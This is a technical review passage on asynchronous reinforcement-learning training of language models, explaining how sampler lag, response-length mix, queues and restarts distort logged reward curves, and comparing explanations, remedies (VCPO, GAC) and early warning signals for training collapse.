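The reward curve of an asynchronous run plots the scores of the rollouts in each training batch. It therefore measures the sampler that wrote them, not the learner at that update. If the policy's true success rate after update $t$ is $J(t)$ and the batch has a lag of $k(t)$, the expected logged reward is

$$R_{\text{log}}(t) = J\big(t - k(t)\big),$$

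provided that the batch contains a representative mix of prompts and responses. A flat stretch or a jump can come from the speed of learning, from a change in lag, or from a change in the mix.

### The staircase

Song and colleagues model the simplest case, in which the sampler gets new weights every $S$ updates and rollouts never wait in a queue. The lag rises from 0 to $S-1$ and returns to 0 at each transfer. The sampler's weights don't change between transfers, so its expected reward is constant, although the average reward still varies from batch to batch.

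Suppose that true success starts at 50% and rises by 0.2 points per update, and that $S$ is 32.

| Learner updates | Learner's true success | Expected logged reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 50.0% to 56.2% | 50.0% |
| 32–63 | 56.4% to 62.6% | 56.4% |
| 64–95 | 62.8% to 69.0% | 62.8% |

The model improves steadily, but the logged reward stays flat for 32 updates and then jumps by 6.4 points. On average, it is 3.1 points too low. Validation tests the learner's current weights, so validation accuracy can rise while the logged training reward is flat.

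The staircase is derived from the mechanism rather than measured. Song and colleagues trained with intervals of 8, 16 and 32 updates but do not report reward steps at the transfers. Noise could easily hide such steps. With 128 independent responses per batch and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of one logged value is 4.4 points, so a step of 6.4 points would be hard to see. Averaging each block of 32 updates reduces the error to 0.8 points and would make the step clear. A moving average over 32 updates would instead smooth the steps into a ramp.

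Jumps in reward are also small when learning is slow. *DORA* measured an improvement of 0.113 points per training step in one run, so a lag of three steps would lower the logged reward by only 0.34 points. Pipelines that transfer weights after every update have no long plateaus, and a queue that mixes samples from several sampler versions makes each jump more gradual.

A constant lag delays the reward curve without adding steps. Zheng and colleagues ran experiments in which the original model generated all the responses for the first 256 updates, so a reward logged at training time has to stay flat for that long, even if the learner is improving. Plotting reward against the model version that generated each rollout removes both the delay and the steps.

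### Learning that slows while the run looks healthy

In a staircase, the learner keeps improving while the logged reward is flat. But the methods that protect a run from stale samples can slow the learning itself by removing or shrinking gradients. The run may then show low KL divergence, stable entropy and no alarming spikes. The table lists the log to check for each cause, and includes two causes of plateaus unrelated to lag.

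| Cause | What to log | What points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Share of tokens with a nonzero advantage but no gradient | The share rises with lag and falls after each transfer |
| Masking | Shares of responses and tokens removed, by length and position | Long responses, or their openings, lose the most |
| Capped weights | Average weight before and after the cap | The cap removes much of the total weight |
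| Reduced learning rate | Rate actually applied, and its running total | The total grows slowly |
| Groups that score alike | Shares of groups that are all correct and all wrong | Either share is large |
| Tasks beyond the model | Successes among several hundred fresh responses per prompt | There are none |

**Clipping.** Suppose the sampler gets new weights every 32 updates and a useful token reaches the upper clipping bound after five. For the other 27 updates, the token's own gradient can no longer raise its probability, even when the token appears in correct responses. The overall share of clipped tokens can still be small, since clipping tends to affect a few tokens at high-entropy positions. Reporting the clipped share separately for those positions would make the problem easier to see. He and colleagues warn that the bias from clipping can slow convergence.

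**Masking.** The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a mask that removes tokens from the loss if they are too stale. The system in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* masks the stale beginning of a trajectory and drops the whole trajectory if too few of its tokens are fresh.

Such masks mostly remove tokens from the beginnings of long responses. Suppose that ten successive versions of the model each write a tenth of a response, that the learner trains on it while still at the tenth version, and that the mask removes tokens more than four versions old. The learner then trains only on the second half of the response and learns nothing from the first half, where the model chose its approach to the problem. If the model needs a better approach to hard problems, reward on them could stay flat even though the learner trains on many of their tokens. This is also an inference,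 since neither report measures the effect on learning.

**Capped weights.** If the learner has become ten times as likely as the sampler to write a correct response, a cap of 2 gives that response only a fifth of its proper weight. He and colleagues prove that the bias from capping or masking is at most a constant times the average weight removed, so this average is worth logging. In the earlier batch of four responses, with weights of 0.99, 2.70, 2.70 and 0.36, a cap of 2 removes an average of 0.35 per response, or 21% of the total weight. Masking every response with a weight above 2 removes an average of 1.35, or 80%.

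Gradient size is a poor substitute for this log. Song and colleagues note that Adam, the standard optimizer, can make updates less sensitive to gradient size. Halving every gradient may therefore change little, but losing the few gradients that reinforce a new behaviour can stop the model from learning it.

**Reduced learning rate.** Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with weight transfers every 16 updates at four learning rates. Only the lowest, 10⁻⁷, avoided collapse. Learning was more gradual at that rate, but the training reward reached about 0.65 after about 800 updates. If progress depended only on the learning rate summed over updates, 100 updates at 10⁻⁷ would achieve as much as ten at 10⁻⁶, so a flat stretch of 100 updates would be weak evidence that the model had stopped learning. Methods that lower the rate automatically, as VCPO does when the ESS falls, require logging the applied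 rate instead of the configured one.

Li and colleagues found that early learning was slower at larger lag limits, but their experiment does not show how much each of these causes contributed.

### Plateaus that fresher samples would not end

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same reward. With a success rate of $p$ and eight independent responses, the probability of such a group is

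$$p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

When rewards are pass or fail and each sample is scored against the mean of its group, a prompt gives no gradient if all its samples get the same reward. With eight samples per prompt, the chance of this is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. A model that has mastered most of its prompts will therefore get very little gradient, even with no lag and no clipping, and needs harder prompts.

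*DORA* measured the variance of rewards within groups of 16 responses, each scored +1 or −1. It was about 1.0 for prompts with 8 to 11 correct responses, 0.41 for those with 1 to 3, and 0.25 for those with 15 or 16. *DORA* treats this variance as the strength of the GRPO signal, which overstates the differences between groups under standard GRPO. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages about equally large in every group with mixed rewards, so the number of groups with no variance matters more than the amount of variance in the others.

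At the other extreme, the tasks may be too hard. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts contains a success. With 64 such groups per update, a success appears about once every 20 updates. A test for this cause should use fresh responses from the current learner, because stale rollouts may come from a version that could not yet solve the problem.

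The shares of all-correct and all-wrong groups help distinguish these cases from a plateau caused by lag. If most groups have mixed rewards but clipping or masking removes much of their gradient, the learner is discarding information in the batch. If most groups are all-correct or all-wrong, the batch contains little information for clipping or masking to remove.

### Average reward can move while the policy does not

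Suppose a frozen model answers equal numbers of easy and hard prompts. Its responses to the easy prompts are short, and 80% of them are correct. Its responses to the hard prompts are long, and 40% of them are correct. The true average accuracy is 60%.

| What reaches the learner | Share of short responses | Logged reward |
|---|---|---|
| First batches, before any long response finishes | 100% | 80% |
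| Steady flow of both kinds | 50% | 60% |
| A lag limit drops half of the long responses | 67% | 67% |
| A lag limit drops all of the long responses | 100% | 80% |

The fall from 80% to 60% could look like the start of a collapse, and the later rise to 67% like a sudden improvement. Separate curves for the two kinds of prompt would stay flat at 80% and 40%.

Separate curves do not solve the problem if the same prompt can get both short and long responses and the short ones are more often correct. The pipeline would then have to score every response, including those it discards, and average the scores by the model version that started each response. These averages would be available only after the slowest responses had finished.

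Short responses can also score lower than long ones. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts a trajectory as failed if the agent crashes its environment. If many of these crashes happen early in a trajectory, the first batches would contain too many failures, and the logged reward would rise as the longer, successful trajectories arrived.

A pipeline can have this effect if it trains on whatever finishes first. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a production training framework, the learner builds each batch from the groups that have already finished. The learner in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) also processes responses in order of completion, but it updates its weights only after it has processed the whole batch. Because the gradient is a sum over all the responses in the batch, their order doesn't affect the update. However, each update still has to wait for the slowest response.

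### Evidence from real pipelines

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that short responses dominate the first batches of an asynchronous run, but it gives no figures for the effect on reward. DeepSeek's pipeline can discard some of these early responses and limit how many rollouts from each dataset are in progress at once, partly to keep the model from overfitting to short sequences. A skewed mix of responses can therefore distort the logged reward at first and later change the policy through training.

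The pipeline in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* generates several batches' worth of trajectories before the first update, which gives long trajectories time to finish. It then sorts them into bins by length and draws one from each bin for every batch, taking the stalest first. This fixes the shortage of long trajectories but can distort the reward curve. The first several batches can all come from the initial model, so the logged reward may start with a flat stretch. And unless each bin covers an equal share of the model's normal output, a batch's average reward differs from the policy's true average.

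*DORA* provides the best measurement of how lag relates to the mix of easy and hard prompts. The pass rate was 3.3 points lower at a lag of one than at a lag of zero. Easy prompts, those with more than 75% of responses correct, made up 40% of the set at a lag of one and 46% at a lag of zero. If a log switched from fresh to lagged rollouts, the pass rate it recorded would fall by the full 3.3 points.

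The gap vanishes among prompts of similar difficulty, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that harder prompts cause the gap. The difficulty bins are based on pass rates from the same responses, so the rates within each bin could hardly differ much. The speed of learning is better evidence. At 0.113 points per step, one step of lag explains only about 0.1 of the 3.3 points, so most of the gap must have another cause, most likely harder prompts.

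Li and colleagues come closest to measuring the bias from discarding rollouts. When they filtered rollouts by lag alone, the run ended with a higher training reward but lower benchmark accuracy than synchronous training. They conclude that the higher reward "may partly reflect" easier training data. They are right to be cautious, because they measured the link between difficulty and lag in a separate tool-use test with a fixed policy, not in the maths run that produced the reward curves.

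A second possible explanation is their reward function, which penalizes responses that run into the last 4,096 tokens of an 8,192-token budget, while the benchmark score counts only correct answers. A filter that removes long responses would therefore raise the training reward even if those responses were correct as often as short ones. Logging accuracy and the length penalty separately would show how much each contributes.

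He et al. exclude pipelines with timeouts or maximum lags from their convergence analysis, because such filters can favour short responses. Moving long responses to other processors need not cause the same bias. *TailSieve* (2026), which presents such a system, proves that the mix of lengths stays unbiased for a fixed policy when the division of work is stable. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026), a survey, concludes that making generation more efficient changes either the distribution of the training data or the information available to the update.

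### Queues and restarts

A queue affects the logged reward by changing both the lag and the mix of the rollouts. In the unfiltered runs of Li and colleagues, the sampler produced rollouts faster than the learner used them, so the queue grew and the lag from waiting in it rose. While lag is rising, the logged reward improves more slowly than the learner does.

Suppose true success rises by 0.2 points per update and lag grows by one update for every two the learner makes. After 80 updates, the lag is 40 updates, so the learner has gained 16 points but the logged reward has risen by only 8. If the developer clears the queue and the next batch is fresh, the logged reward jumps by the other 8 points. If the lag instead grew by one update for every update the learner makes, the logged curve would be flat, as it is between two transfers in the staircase.

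The order of prompts alone can make a queue fill and drain. Sorting prompts by expected response length helps processors run efficiently because responses of similar length finish together. But *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* warns that sorting the whole dataset this way can make the queue fill during the short responses and drain during the long ones. If the prompts with longer responses were also harder, logged reward would probably drift downwards over each pass through the data. The paper's system avoids this by grouping prompts of similar expected response length into small batches, then mixing short and long batches.

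Starting too many rollouts at once can also disturb the reward curve. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes an early design that added a full batch of new prompts after each training iteration, which caused "severe oscillations in training metrics". This was probably because the short responses from each batch arrived together and the long ones later, although the report does not test this explanation. The final design adds a prompt whenever enough responses, from any group, have finished to make room for the new prompt's group.

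A restart can combine all these effects. If it empties the queue and abandons unfinished responses, the sampler restarts with the latest weights and the short responses come back first. In the frozen-model example, the logged reward would jump from 60% to 80%, then return to 60% as the long responses arrived. Any increase from lower lag would last longer, until the queue filled up again. Neither increase requires the policy to have improved or found an exploit.

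The way the pipeline handles interrupted responses can create a more persistent bias. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on an earlier DeepSeek model family, notes that regenerating interrupted responses from scratch favours short ones, because they are more likely to finish before the next interruption.

Suppose the model answers a prompt with 2,000 tokens half of the time and 20,000 tokens the other half, and is interrupted at random, on average once per 10,000 tokens. The short response finishes without interruption with probability $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$ and the long one with probability $e^{-2} = 0.14$. If the model starts over with a new random response after each interruption, 86% of the finished responses will be short. If short responses succeed 80% of the time and long ones 40%, the logged reward would be 74% instead of 60%.

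DeepSeek's pipeline avoids this by saving every token as the model generates it and resuming from the last one after an interruption. Regenerating with the same random seed would also remove the bias if the generation engine were deterministic, but it would require repeating the computation. *DeepSeek-V4* makes this argument mathematically and does not report how much the bias changed reward in a real run.

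## Collapse, and setting lag and learning rate to avoid it

A collapse can ruin a policy within a few updates, whereas a plateau wastes compute. Papers on collapse in asynchronous training give three explanations: a few responses dominate the update, successive gradients keep pointing the same way, or a bias builds up between weight transfers. Each explanation has its own experiments and remedy.

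Training can collapse without lag. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a fully on-policy GRPO run on an arithmetic puzzle task in which the reward fell to zero around step 900, despite a penalty for moving away from the original model. A pipeline fault that leaves the clip inactive can also cause collapse. The most useful experiments therefore change only the lag or the learning rate.

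### A few responses dominate the update

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths with a maximum lag of ten updates. They weighted each response by its importance ratio and capped the weights at 8. The ESS ratio declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between sampler and learner then spiked, and both training reward and accuracy on 500 held-out problems dropped sharply.

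They attribute this sequence to the variance of the gradient. When the ESS is low, the learner still takes a full-sized step, but the direction depends largely on which responses happened to dominate the gradient. Such a step can move the learner even further from the sampler, which makes the weights of the next stale batch more unequal.

The same pattern appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a maximum lag of 12. With a maximum lag of 10, accuracy on the arithmetic task Countdown fell to nearly zero within about 50 updates. When responses were long and included tool calls, a lag of 2 was enough to make a run collapse.

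The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks. ESS is more sensitive than KL to small differences spread over a long response, so it could fall first even if noisy updates did not cause the collapse.

Limiting the weights did not solve the problem. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues tested truncation and masking with response ratios, token ratios and geometric means, each with thresholds of 2 and 8. Truncating response weights at 8 delayed collapse the longest but did not reliably prevent it. Masking by response ratio removed nearly every response at both thresholds, leaving almost nothing to learn from. M2PO also collapsed at lags of 10 and 12, although Zheng and colleagues had found that it worked on samples 256 updates old. Huang and colleagues suspect that a queue with mixed lags produces a wider spread of ratios than uniformly old data.

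Huang and colleagues ran these GSM8K experiments on A6000 GPUs as a stress test, because the mismatch between the generation and training engines can be larger on them than on newer hardware. Their synchronous run trained smoothly, so the mismatch alone did not cause the collapses, but the same methods might train longer before collapsing on other GPUs.

### VCPO: smaller steps and a less noisy baseline

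Their own method, VCPO, keeps the cap of 8 and adds two measures against noisy updates. One of them lowers the learning rate when the ESS falls. A common rule for Adam-type optimizers lets the learning rate grow with the square root of the batch size. VCPO applies this rule to the effective batch size:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the configured learning rate, $\rho$ is the current ESS ratio, calculated from uncapped weights, and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the ESS ratio in on-policy training. In the tool-use runs, $\rho_{\text{on}}$ was 0.55, so if $\rho$ fell to 0.10, VCPO would multiply the learning rate by $\sqrt{0.10/0.55} = 0.43$.

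The other measure replaces the baseline that VCPO subtracts from each reward. With $w_i$ for the weight of response $i$, $R_i$ for its reward and $g_i$ for the gradient of its log-probability, the new baseline is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2}.$$

Responses with large weights and large gradients add the most noise, so they influence the baseline most. The earlier batch had seven weights of 1 and one of 8. If the heavy response earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125, and subtracting it gives the heavy response a coefficient of 8 × 0.875 = 7 and each of the others −0.125. If all the gradients are equally large, the new baseline is 64 / 71 = 0.90, which gives coefficients of 0.79 and −0.90, so the heavy response no longer dominates.

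With exact importance weights, subtracting a constant baseline does not change the expected gradient. VCPO caps the weights and estimates the baseline from the same batch, so this no longer holds exactly.

The formula requires the size of each response's gradient before the baseline is known, which would normally take a second backward pass. VCPO avoids this by accumulating two sums in a single pass, one with rewards and one without, and combining them afterwards. This adds 14% to memory use and 19% to the time per step, whereas a second pass would roughly double the time.

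The table compares VCPO with synchronous training on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Maximum lag | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | Synchronous GPU-hours | VCPO GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

VCPO also remained stable at a maximum lag of 128 and matched synchronous performance, although a lag of ten already gave the full speed-up in these runs. A stable method can still learn slowly, as shown by VCPO's low scores with the two larger models in the tests by He and colleagues.

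A lower learning rate would help under any of the three explanations, because it also slows the learner's movement away from the sampler, so its benefit doesn't favor the variance explanation. Better evidence for that explanation comes from a test at a lag of ten in which Huang and colleagues added each measure separately. The new baseline alone improved stability and accuracy, without a lower learning rate or fresher samples.

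Two simpler remedies worked less well. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ throughout the run made training more stable, but learning was slower and final accuracy lower than with VCPO. Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not prevent collapse at a lag of 12 and lowered the best accuracy the run reached.

### Successive gradients point the same way

*GAC* looks at the direction of the updates instead of their noise. It measures the cosine similarity between the gradients of two consecutive updates,

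$$c_t = \frac{g_t \cdot g_{t-1}}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_{t-1}\|},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In synchronous training, it stayed close to zero. For Qwen3-1.7B, its absolute value was below 0.05 in 91% of the updates after the first 50.

The experiment trained this model on maths with four levels of staleness at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

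| Staleness in updates | Gradient similarity | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near zero throughout | None |
| 8 | Spikes around step 180 | Around step 220 |
| 16 | Rises from about step 80 | Around step 150 |
| 32 | Very large swings | Around step 130 |

None of the three stale runs recovered. The error in a stale gradient depends on how far the learner has moved since it was at the sampler's version, and that movement is the sum of the most recent updates. In the proposed mechanism, if the error points in the direction of that movement, each new update partly repeats the previous ones, and the learner moves much farther than it otherwise would. Sixteen equal steps move it sixteen step lengths if they are all in the same direction, but only about four if their directions are unrelated.

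The paper's convergence theorem assumes that the error reinforces recent updates, so it does not explain why the error would do this. The measurements also combine two kinds of instability, because *GAC* reports the absolute value of the similarity. A strongly negative similarity means that the learner is reversing its last step rather than moving too far in one direction.

The remedy, gradient alignment control (GAC), acts on the gradient just before the optimizer uses it:

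- If the absolute similarity is at most 0.05, GAC leaves the gradient unchanged.
- If it is between 0.05 and 0.3, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one. At a similarity of 0.20, it multiplies that part by 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.
- If it is 0.3 or more, GAC skips the update.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven maths benchmarks. All methods except synchronous GRPO used a staleness of 16 in training. BAPO adjusts the clipping bounds during training.

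| Model | Synchronous GRPO | GRPO | M2PO | BAPO | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 22.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 47.0 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 49.3 | 53.7 |

In tests, all on maths problems, GAC almost closed the gap to synchronous training on every model and stayed stable at a staleness of 32. It requires storing only one extra gradient. Nine combinations of nearby thresholds gave accuracies from 24.9% to 27.1% on one benchmark, so the exact values do not seem to matter much.

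The thresholds suit some models better than others. In synchronous training of the Llama model, 17% of updates exceeded 0.05, so GAC would alter them even though they were healthy. Logging skipped updates is also useful, because a run that skips many of them will stop improving and may look like one of the plateaus in the previous section.

### Bias builds up between weight transfers

Song and colleagues ask how lag and learning rate jointly determine whether a run collapses, and when. Their argument has five steps:

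1. Between two weight transfers, the learner moves away from the sampler. After $k$ updates at learning rate $\eta$, the distance is at most proportional to $k\eta$.
2. The gradient from stale samples differs from the gradient that fresh samples would give. This bias is at most proportional to the distance, so its upper limit rises with $k\eta$ and returns to zero at each transfer. The average lag is $(S-1)/2$, which makes the average limit roughly proportional to $S\eta$.
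3. If the bias pushes the learner further in the direction it has already moved, it can sustain itself. Above a threshold of $S\eta$, the push outweighs the noise in the gradient and the drift continues from one transfer to the next. Below the threshold, it dies out.
4. Adam largely removes differences in gradient size. Once the direction is consistent, the weights therefore move at a nearly constant speed per unit of learning rate, and more lag hardly makes them move faster.
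5. Reward collapses when the learner has moved a certain distance from its initial weights, beyond which the stale samples no longer guide it reliably. At constant speed, the number of updates this takes is proportional to $1/\eta$.

Song and colleagues prove the limit in step 2 under smoothness assumptions. They have not measured the drift directly, and the other steps are a model that could explain their results.

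Step 3 also depends on the sign of the bias. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards is one source of self-reinforcing bias. If the sampler solved a prompt 20% of the time and the learner now solves it 30% of the time, the standard deviation in very large groups is 0.40 for the sampler's rewards and 0.46 for the learner's. Dividing by the smaller number makes the stale advantages about 15% too large, which speeds up a change already under way. The effect reverses for prompts with success rates above 50%. The effect also depends on group size, and it disappears in groups of two or three in the simplified case that Song and colleagues calculate.

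### The two scaling laws

The experiments used GRPO with its ordinary clip and no other correction for lag. Song and colleagues trained two Llama models on 7,500 maths problems with three synchronization intervals and four constant learning rates. They then trained Qwen3-8B on a different set of maths problems with $S = 16$. The table gives the recorded number of updates before collapse. "Stable" means they saw no collapse before they stopped the run.

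| Model and interval | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B, $S=8$ | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| Llama 1B and 3B, $S=16$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| Llama 1B and 3B, $S=32$ | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |
| Qwen3-8B, $S=16$ | 64 | 128 | 320 | Stable |

The Llama results suggest that the stability boundary depends on the product of the interval $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$. Every run with $S\eta$ up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Four longer runs of the 3B model at $S = 32$, with learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, all remained stable for about 1,400 updates. This narrows the boundary for that model to between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

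The time of collapse, in contrast, depends on the learning rate alone. In all nine collapsing configurations of each Llama model, the number of updates before collapse multiplied by the learning rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. For Qwen3-8B, the product is twice as large, at 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The Qwen runs all used the same interval, so they support the link between learning rate and time of collapse but can't show whether the interval also matters.

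Song and colleagues repeated the 3B runs at $S = 32$ with two more random seeds, and at each learning rate, all three runs collapsed at the same recorded time. They stopped each run once it had collapsed, so these experiments do not show whether reward would have recovered.

### Choosing an interval and a learning rate

Under these laws, lowering the learning rate can either delay collapse or prevent it. At $S = 16$, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ delayed the Llama collapse from update 32 to update 160, but the run was still unstable. Halving the rate to 10⁻⁷ moved the run across the stability boundary, and it survived past update 320, when an unstable run at that rate would have collapsed.

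The narrower range from the 3B runs gives estimates for other intervals. Dividing 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ by $S$ gives:

| Interval | Learning rate that should be stable | Learning rate that should collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

The last row is measured. The others are mostly extrapolated, but they agree with the grid. A developer who wants to double the interval from 16 to 32 should halve the learning rate from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, then test the new setting for as long as the real run will last.

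Another model or dataset needs a new set of short trial runs to measure these numbers. Testing a few combinations of $S$ and $\eta$ on both sides of the boundary gives the largest safe product. Several collapsed runs give the budget, and dividing it by a planned learning rate gives the number of updates that a test must exceed. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a test has to last well over 320 updates with the Llama budget. The Qwen3-8B budget raises that threshold to 640, so the Llama figure is too low for that model.

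A larger interval often isn't worth the lower learning rate it requires. If progress depends on the learning rate summed over updates, halving the rate halves the progress per update, so updates would have to come twice as fast to compensate. In the AReaL experiments, raising the staleness limit from two training steps to eight increased throughput by only 4%. Once the processors are busy, a shorter interval with a higher learning rate is likely to train the model faster, unless weight transfers are slow.

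The calibration has limits. When the learning rate changes, the budget is a sum over updates. It applies only while the drift continues, and lowering the learning rate may stop the drift. At $S = 1$, the bias in this model vanishes, but a run can still collapse for other reasons.

The boundary also moves when the training objective changes. VCPO was stable with a configured learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a maximum lag of 128. Even if the average lag was only 64, the product of average lag and learning rate was about 40 times the level at which the 3B Llama model collapsed. VCPO reduces the learning rate, but by at most a factor of $\sqrt{512} \approx 23$ with a batch of 512 responses, the size Huang and colleagues used in their main maths runs. The rest of the difference must come from VCPO's weights and baseline, or from the model itself.

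### Does more lag bring collapse forward?

Studies disagree on whether staler rollouts make training collapse sooner. In *GAC*, the most stale run collapsed about 90 steps before the least stale one, but Song and colleagues, using the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶, recorded collapse at the same time at every interval.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Song and colleagues date a collapse. They use the sampler version, so every recorded time is a multiple of $S$. At $S = 32$, a recorded time of 32 means only that the policy collapsed at some point during the first 32 updates.

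| Staleness or interval | Collapse in *GAC* | Recorded by Song and colleagues (Llama) | Possible time of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 220 | 32 | 25–32 |
| 16 | About 150 | 32 | 17–32 |
| 32 | About 130 | 32 | 1–32 |

The failure times were recorded so coarsely that the Llama runs could have failed after 30, 20 and 18 updates, nearly the same proportions as in *GAC*, and still have identical recorded times. The results at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ rule out an effect of lag as large as in *GAC*, but not a moderate one. At that rate, the model failed between updates 57 and 64 at $S = 8$ and between updates 49 and 64 at $S = 16$. The less stale run therefore lasted at most about a third longer, whereas the difference in *GAC* was almost half.

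Converting the *GAC* times to sampler versions would probably widen the gap. If its reward curves plot each reward at the update where the learner used it, the failing samples came from sampler versions that were 8, 16 and 32 updates older, at about steps 212, 134 and 98.

The training set-ups also differ. In *GAC*, the sampler is always the stated number of updates behind. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, the lag returns to zero at each transfer, so it averages only 3.5, 7.5 and 15.5 updates. The models come from different families. *GAC* sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, while Song and colleagues sampled from the model's unmodified probabilities.

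The model by Song and colleagues allows for both results, which makes it harder to refute. In the model, lag has no effect on when collapse happens only if the drift is already as consistent as it can be (step 4). If the drift is less consistent, more lag makes the learner move faster and collapse sooner, which might describe the *GAC* runs.

Their data fit its simplest version poorly. With the simplest feedback curve in their paper, the drift should be only partly consistent near the stability boundary, and the run at $S = 32$ and 10⁻⁷ should need at least 1.5 times the total learning rate of the run at $S = 8$ and 10⁻⁶. The recorded times allow a factor of at most 1.33. Song and colleagues show that a different curve could make the drift jump to full consistency at the boundary, but they have not measured whether this happens. Recording the learner's success on fresh samples every few updates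 would settle the timing question.

For planning a run, the two sets of results differ less than they seem to. Quadrupling the lag in *GAC* made collapse come about 40% sooner, while cutting the learning rate to a fifth in the Llama runs delayed it fivefold. In both cases learning rate affects the timing more than lag does, but additional lag may still shorten an unstable run.

### High variance and aligned gradients are different failures

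The variance and alignment explanations predict opposite gradient patterns. If noise dominates, the similarity between successive gradients is close to zero. A high similarity means they share a strong signal, which may be a bias.

The findings probably differ because the experiments used different training objectives. Huang and colleagues weighted whole responses, while Song and colleagues, like *GAC*, used GRPO's token ratios and clip, which have less variance but more bias. Each team may have found the weakness of its own objective. This is an inference, and logging both the ESS and the gradient similarity in runs with each objective would test it.

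### Early and late signs of collapse

Which signal gives the earliest warning probably depends on the objective for the same reason.

| Signal | When it changed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ESS ratio | Before KL and reward, in runs with response weights | No measured lead time in updates |
| Gradient similarity | 40 to 70 steps before collapse in *GAC*, but close to it near Song and colleagues' boundary | Can also rise early in stable runs |
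| Low-ratio tokens with negative advantages | Before collapse, in runs with very wide clipping bounds | Tested with unusually loose clipping |
| KL between sampler and learner | After the ESS ratio, around the fall in reward | Leaves little time to react |
| Gradient size | Brief spike, then rapid collapse | Leaves little time to react |
| Training reward | At the collapse itself | Comes from an older policy |

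In their summary for a general audience, Huang and colleagues call falling ESS "a reliable leading indicator of training collapse". ESS fell before each collapse they show, but they do not report how often it falls without a collapse, which a developer would need to know before using it as an alarm. Yang and colleagues found a similar link between policy mismatch and collapse when they compared lags of one and eight with other settings fixed. They caution that this comparison does not establish a single threshold at which lag causes collapse.

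The usefulness of gradient similarity as a warning of collapse depends on the run. At the two highest learning rates, Song and colleagues found that it was elevated for much of the short time before collapse. Near the boundary, at $S = 32$ and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, it fell to about 0.05, as in a stable run, and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped. All three seeds showed this pattern, so a low value does not prove that a run is stable.

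The late rise may be due to the optimizer. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can move as far as one with a large gradient. The similarity is calculated from the gradients before this rescaling, and the noisiest weights dominate it. Song and colleagues give a made-up case in which a group of weights accounts for only a millionth of the gradient noise but has a signal ten times its own noise. The group's updates would be almost perfectly consistent, but the overall similarity would be about 0.0001. Measuring the similarity of the optimizer's actual updates might give an earlier warning, though momentum makes successive updates similar even in healthy runs.

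With very wide clipping, tokens with low ratios and negative advantages appear before the collapse, so they also serve as a warning. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* linked these tokens to instability. Their share is easy to log because the pipeline already calculates both the ratio and the advantage.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, claims that warning signs appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. It calls entropy the best predictor and recommends intervening when entropy per token stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. The guide presents its thresholds as starting points, and they don't come from a controlled test. Entropy also falls in successful training as a model becomes more certain, so the right threshold depends on the model and the task.

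In some of these runs, the collapse cannot be predicted from the reward curve. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, Qwen3-8B made rapid early gains and did not collapse until update 320. At 10⁻⁷, it learned more slowly but remained stable. A developer who compared the two runs at update 300 and kept the faster one would have chosen the one about to collapse. Lowering the learning rate slightly could have made the instability harder to notice, since an unstable run then improves for longer before it collapses.

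## Pipeline faults that look like staleness

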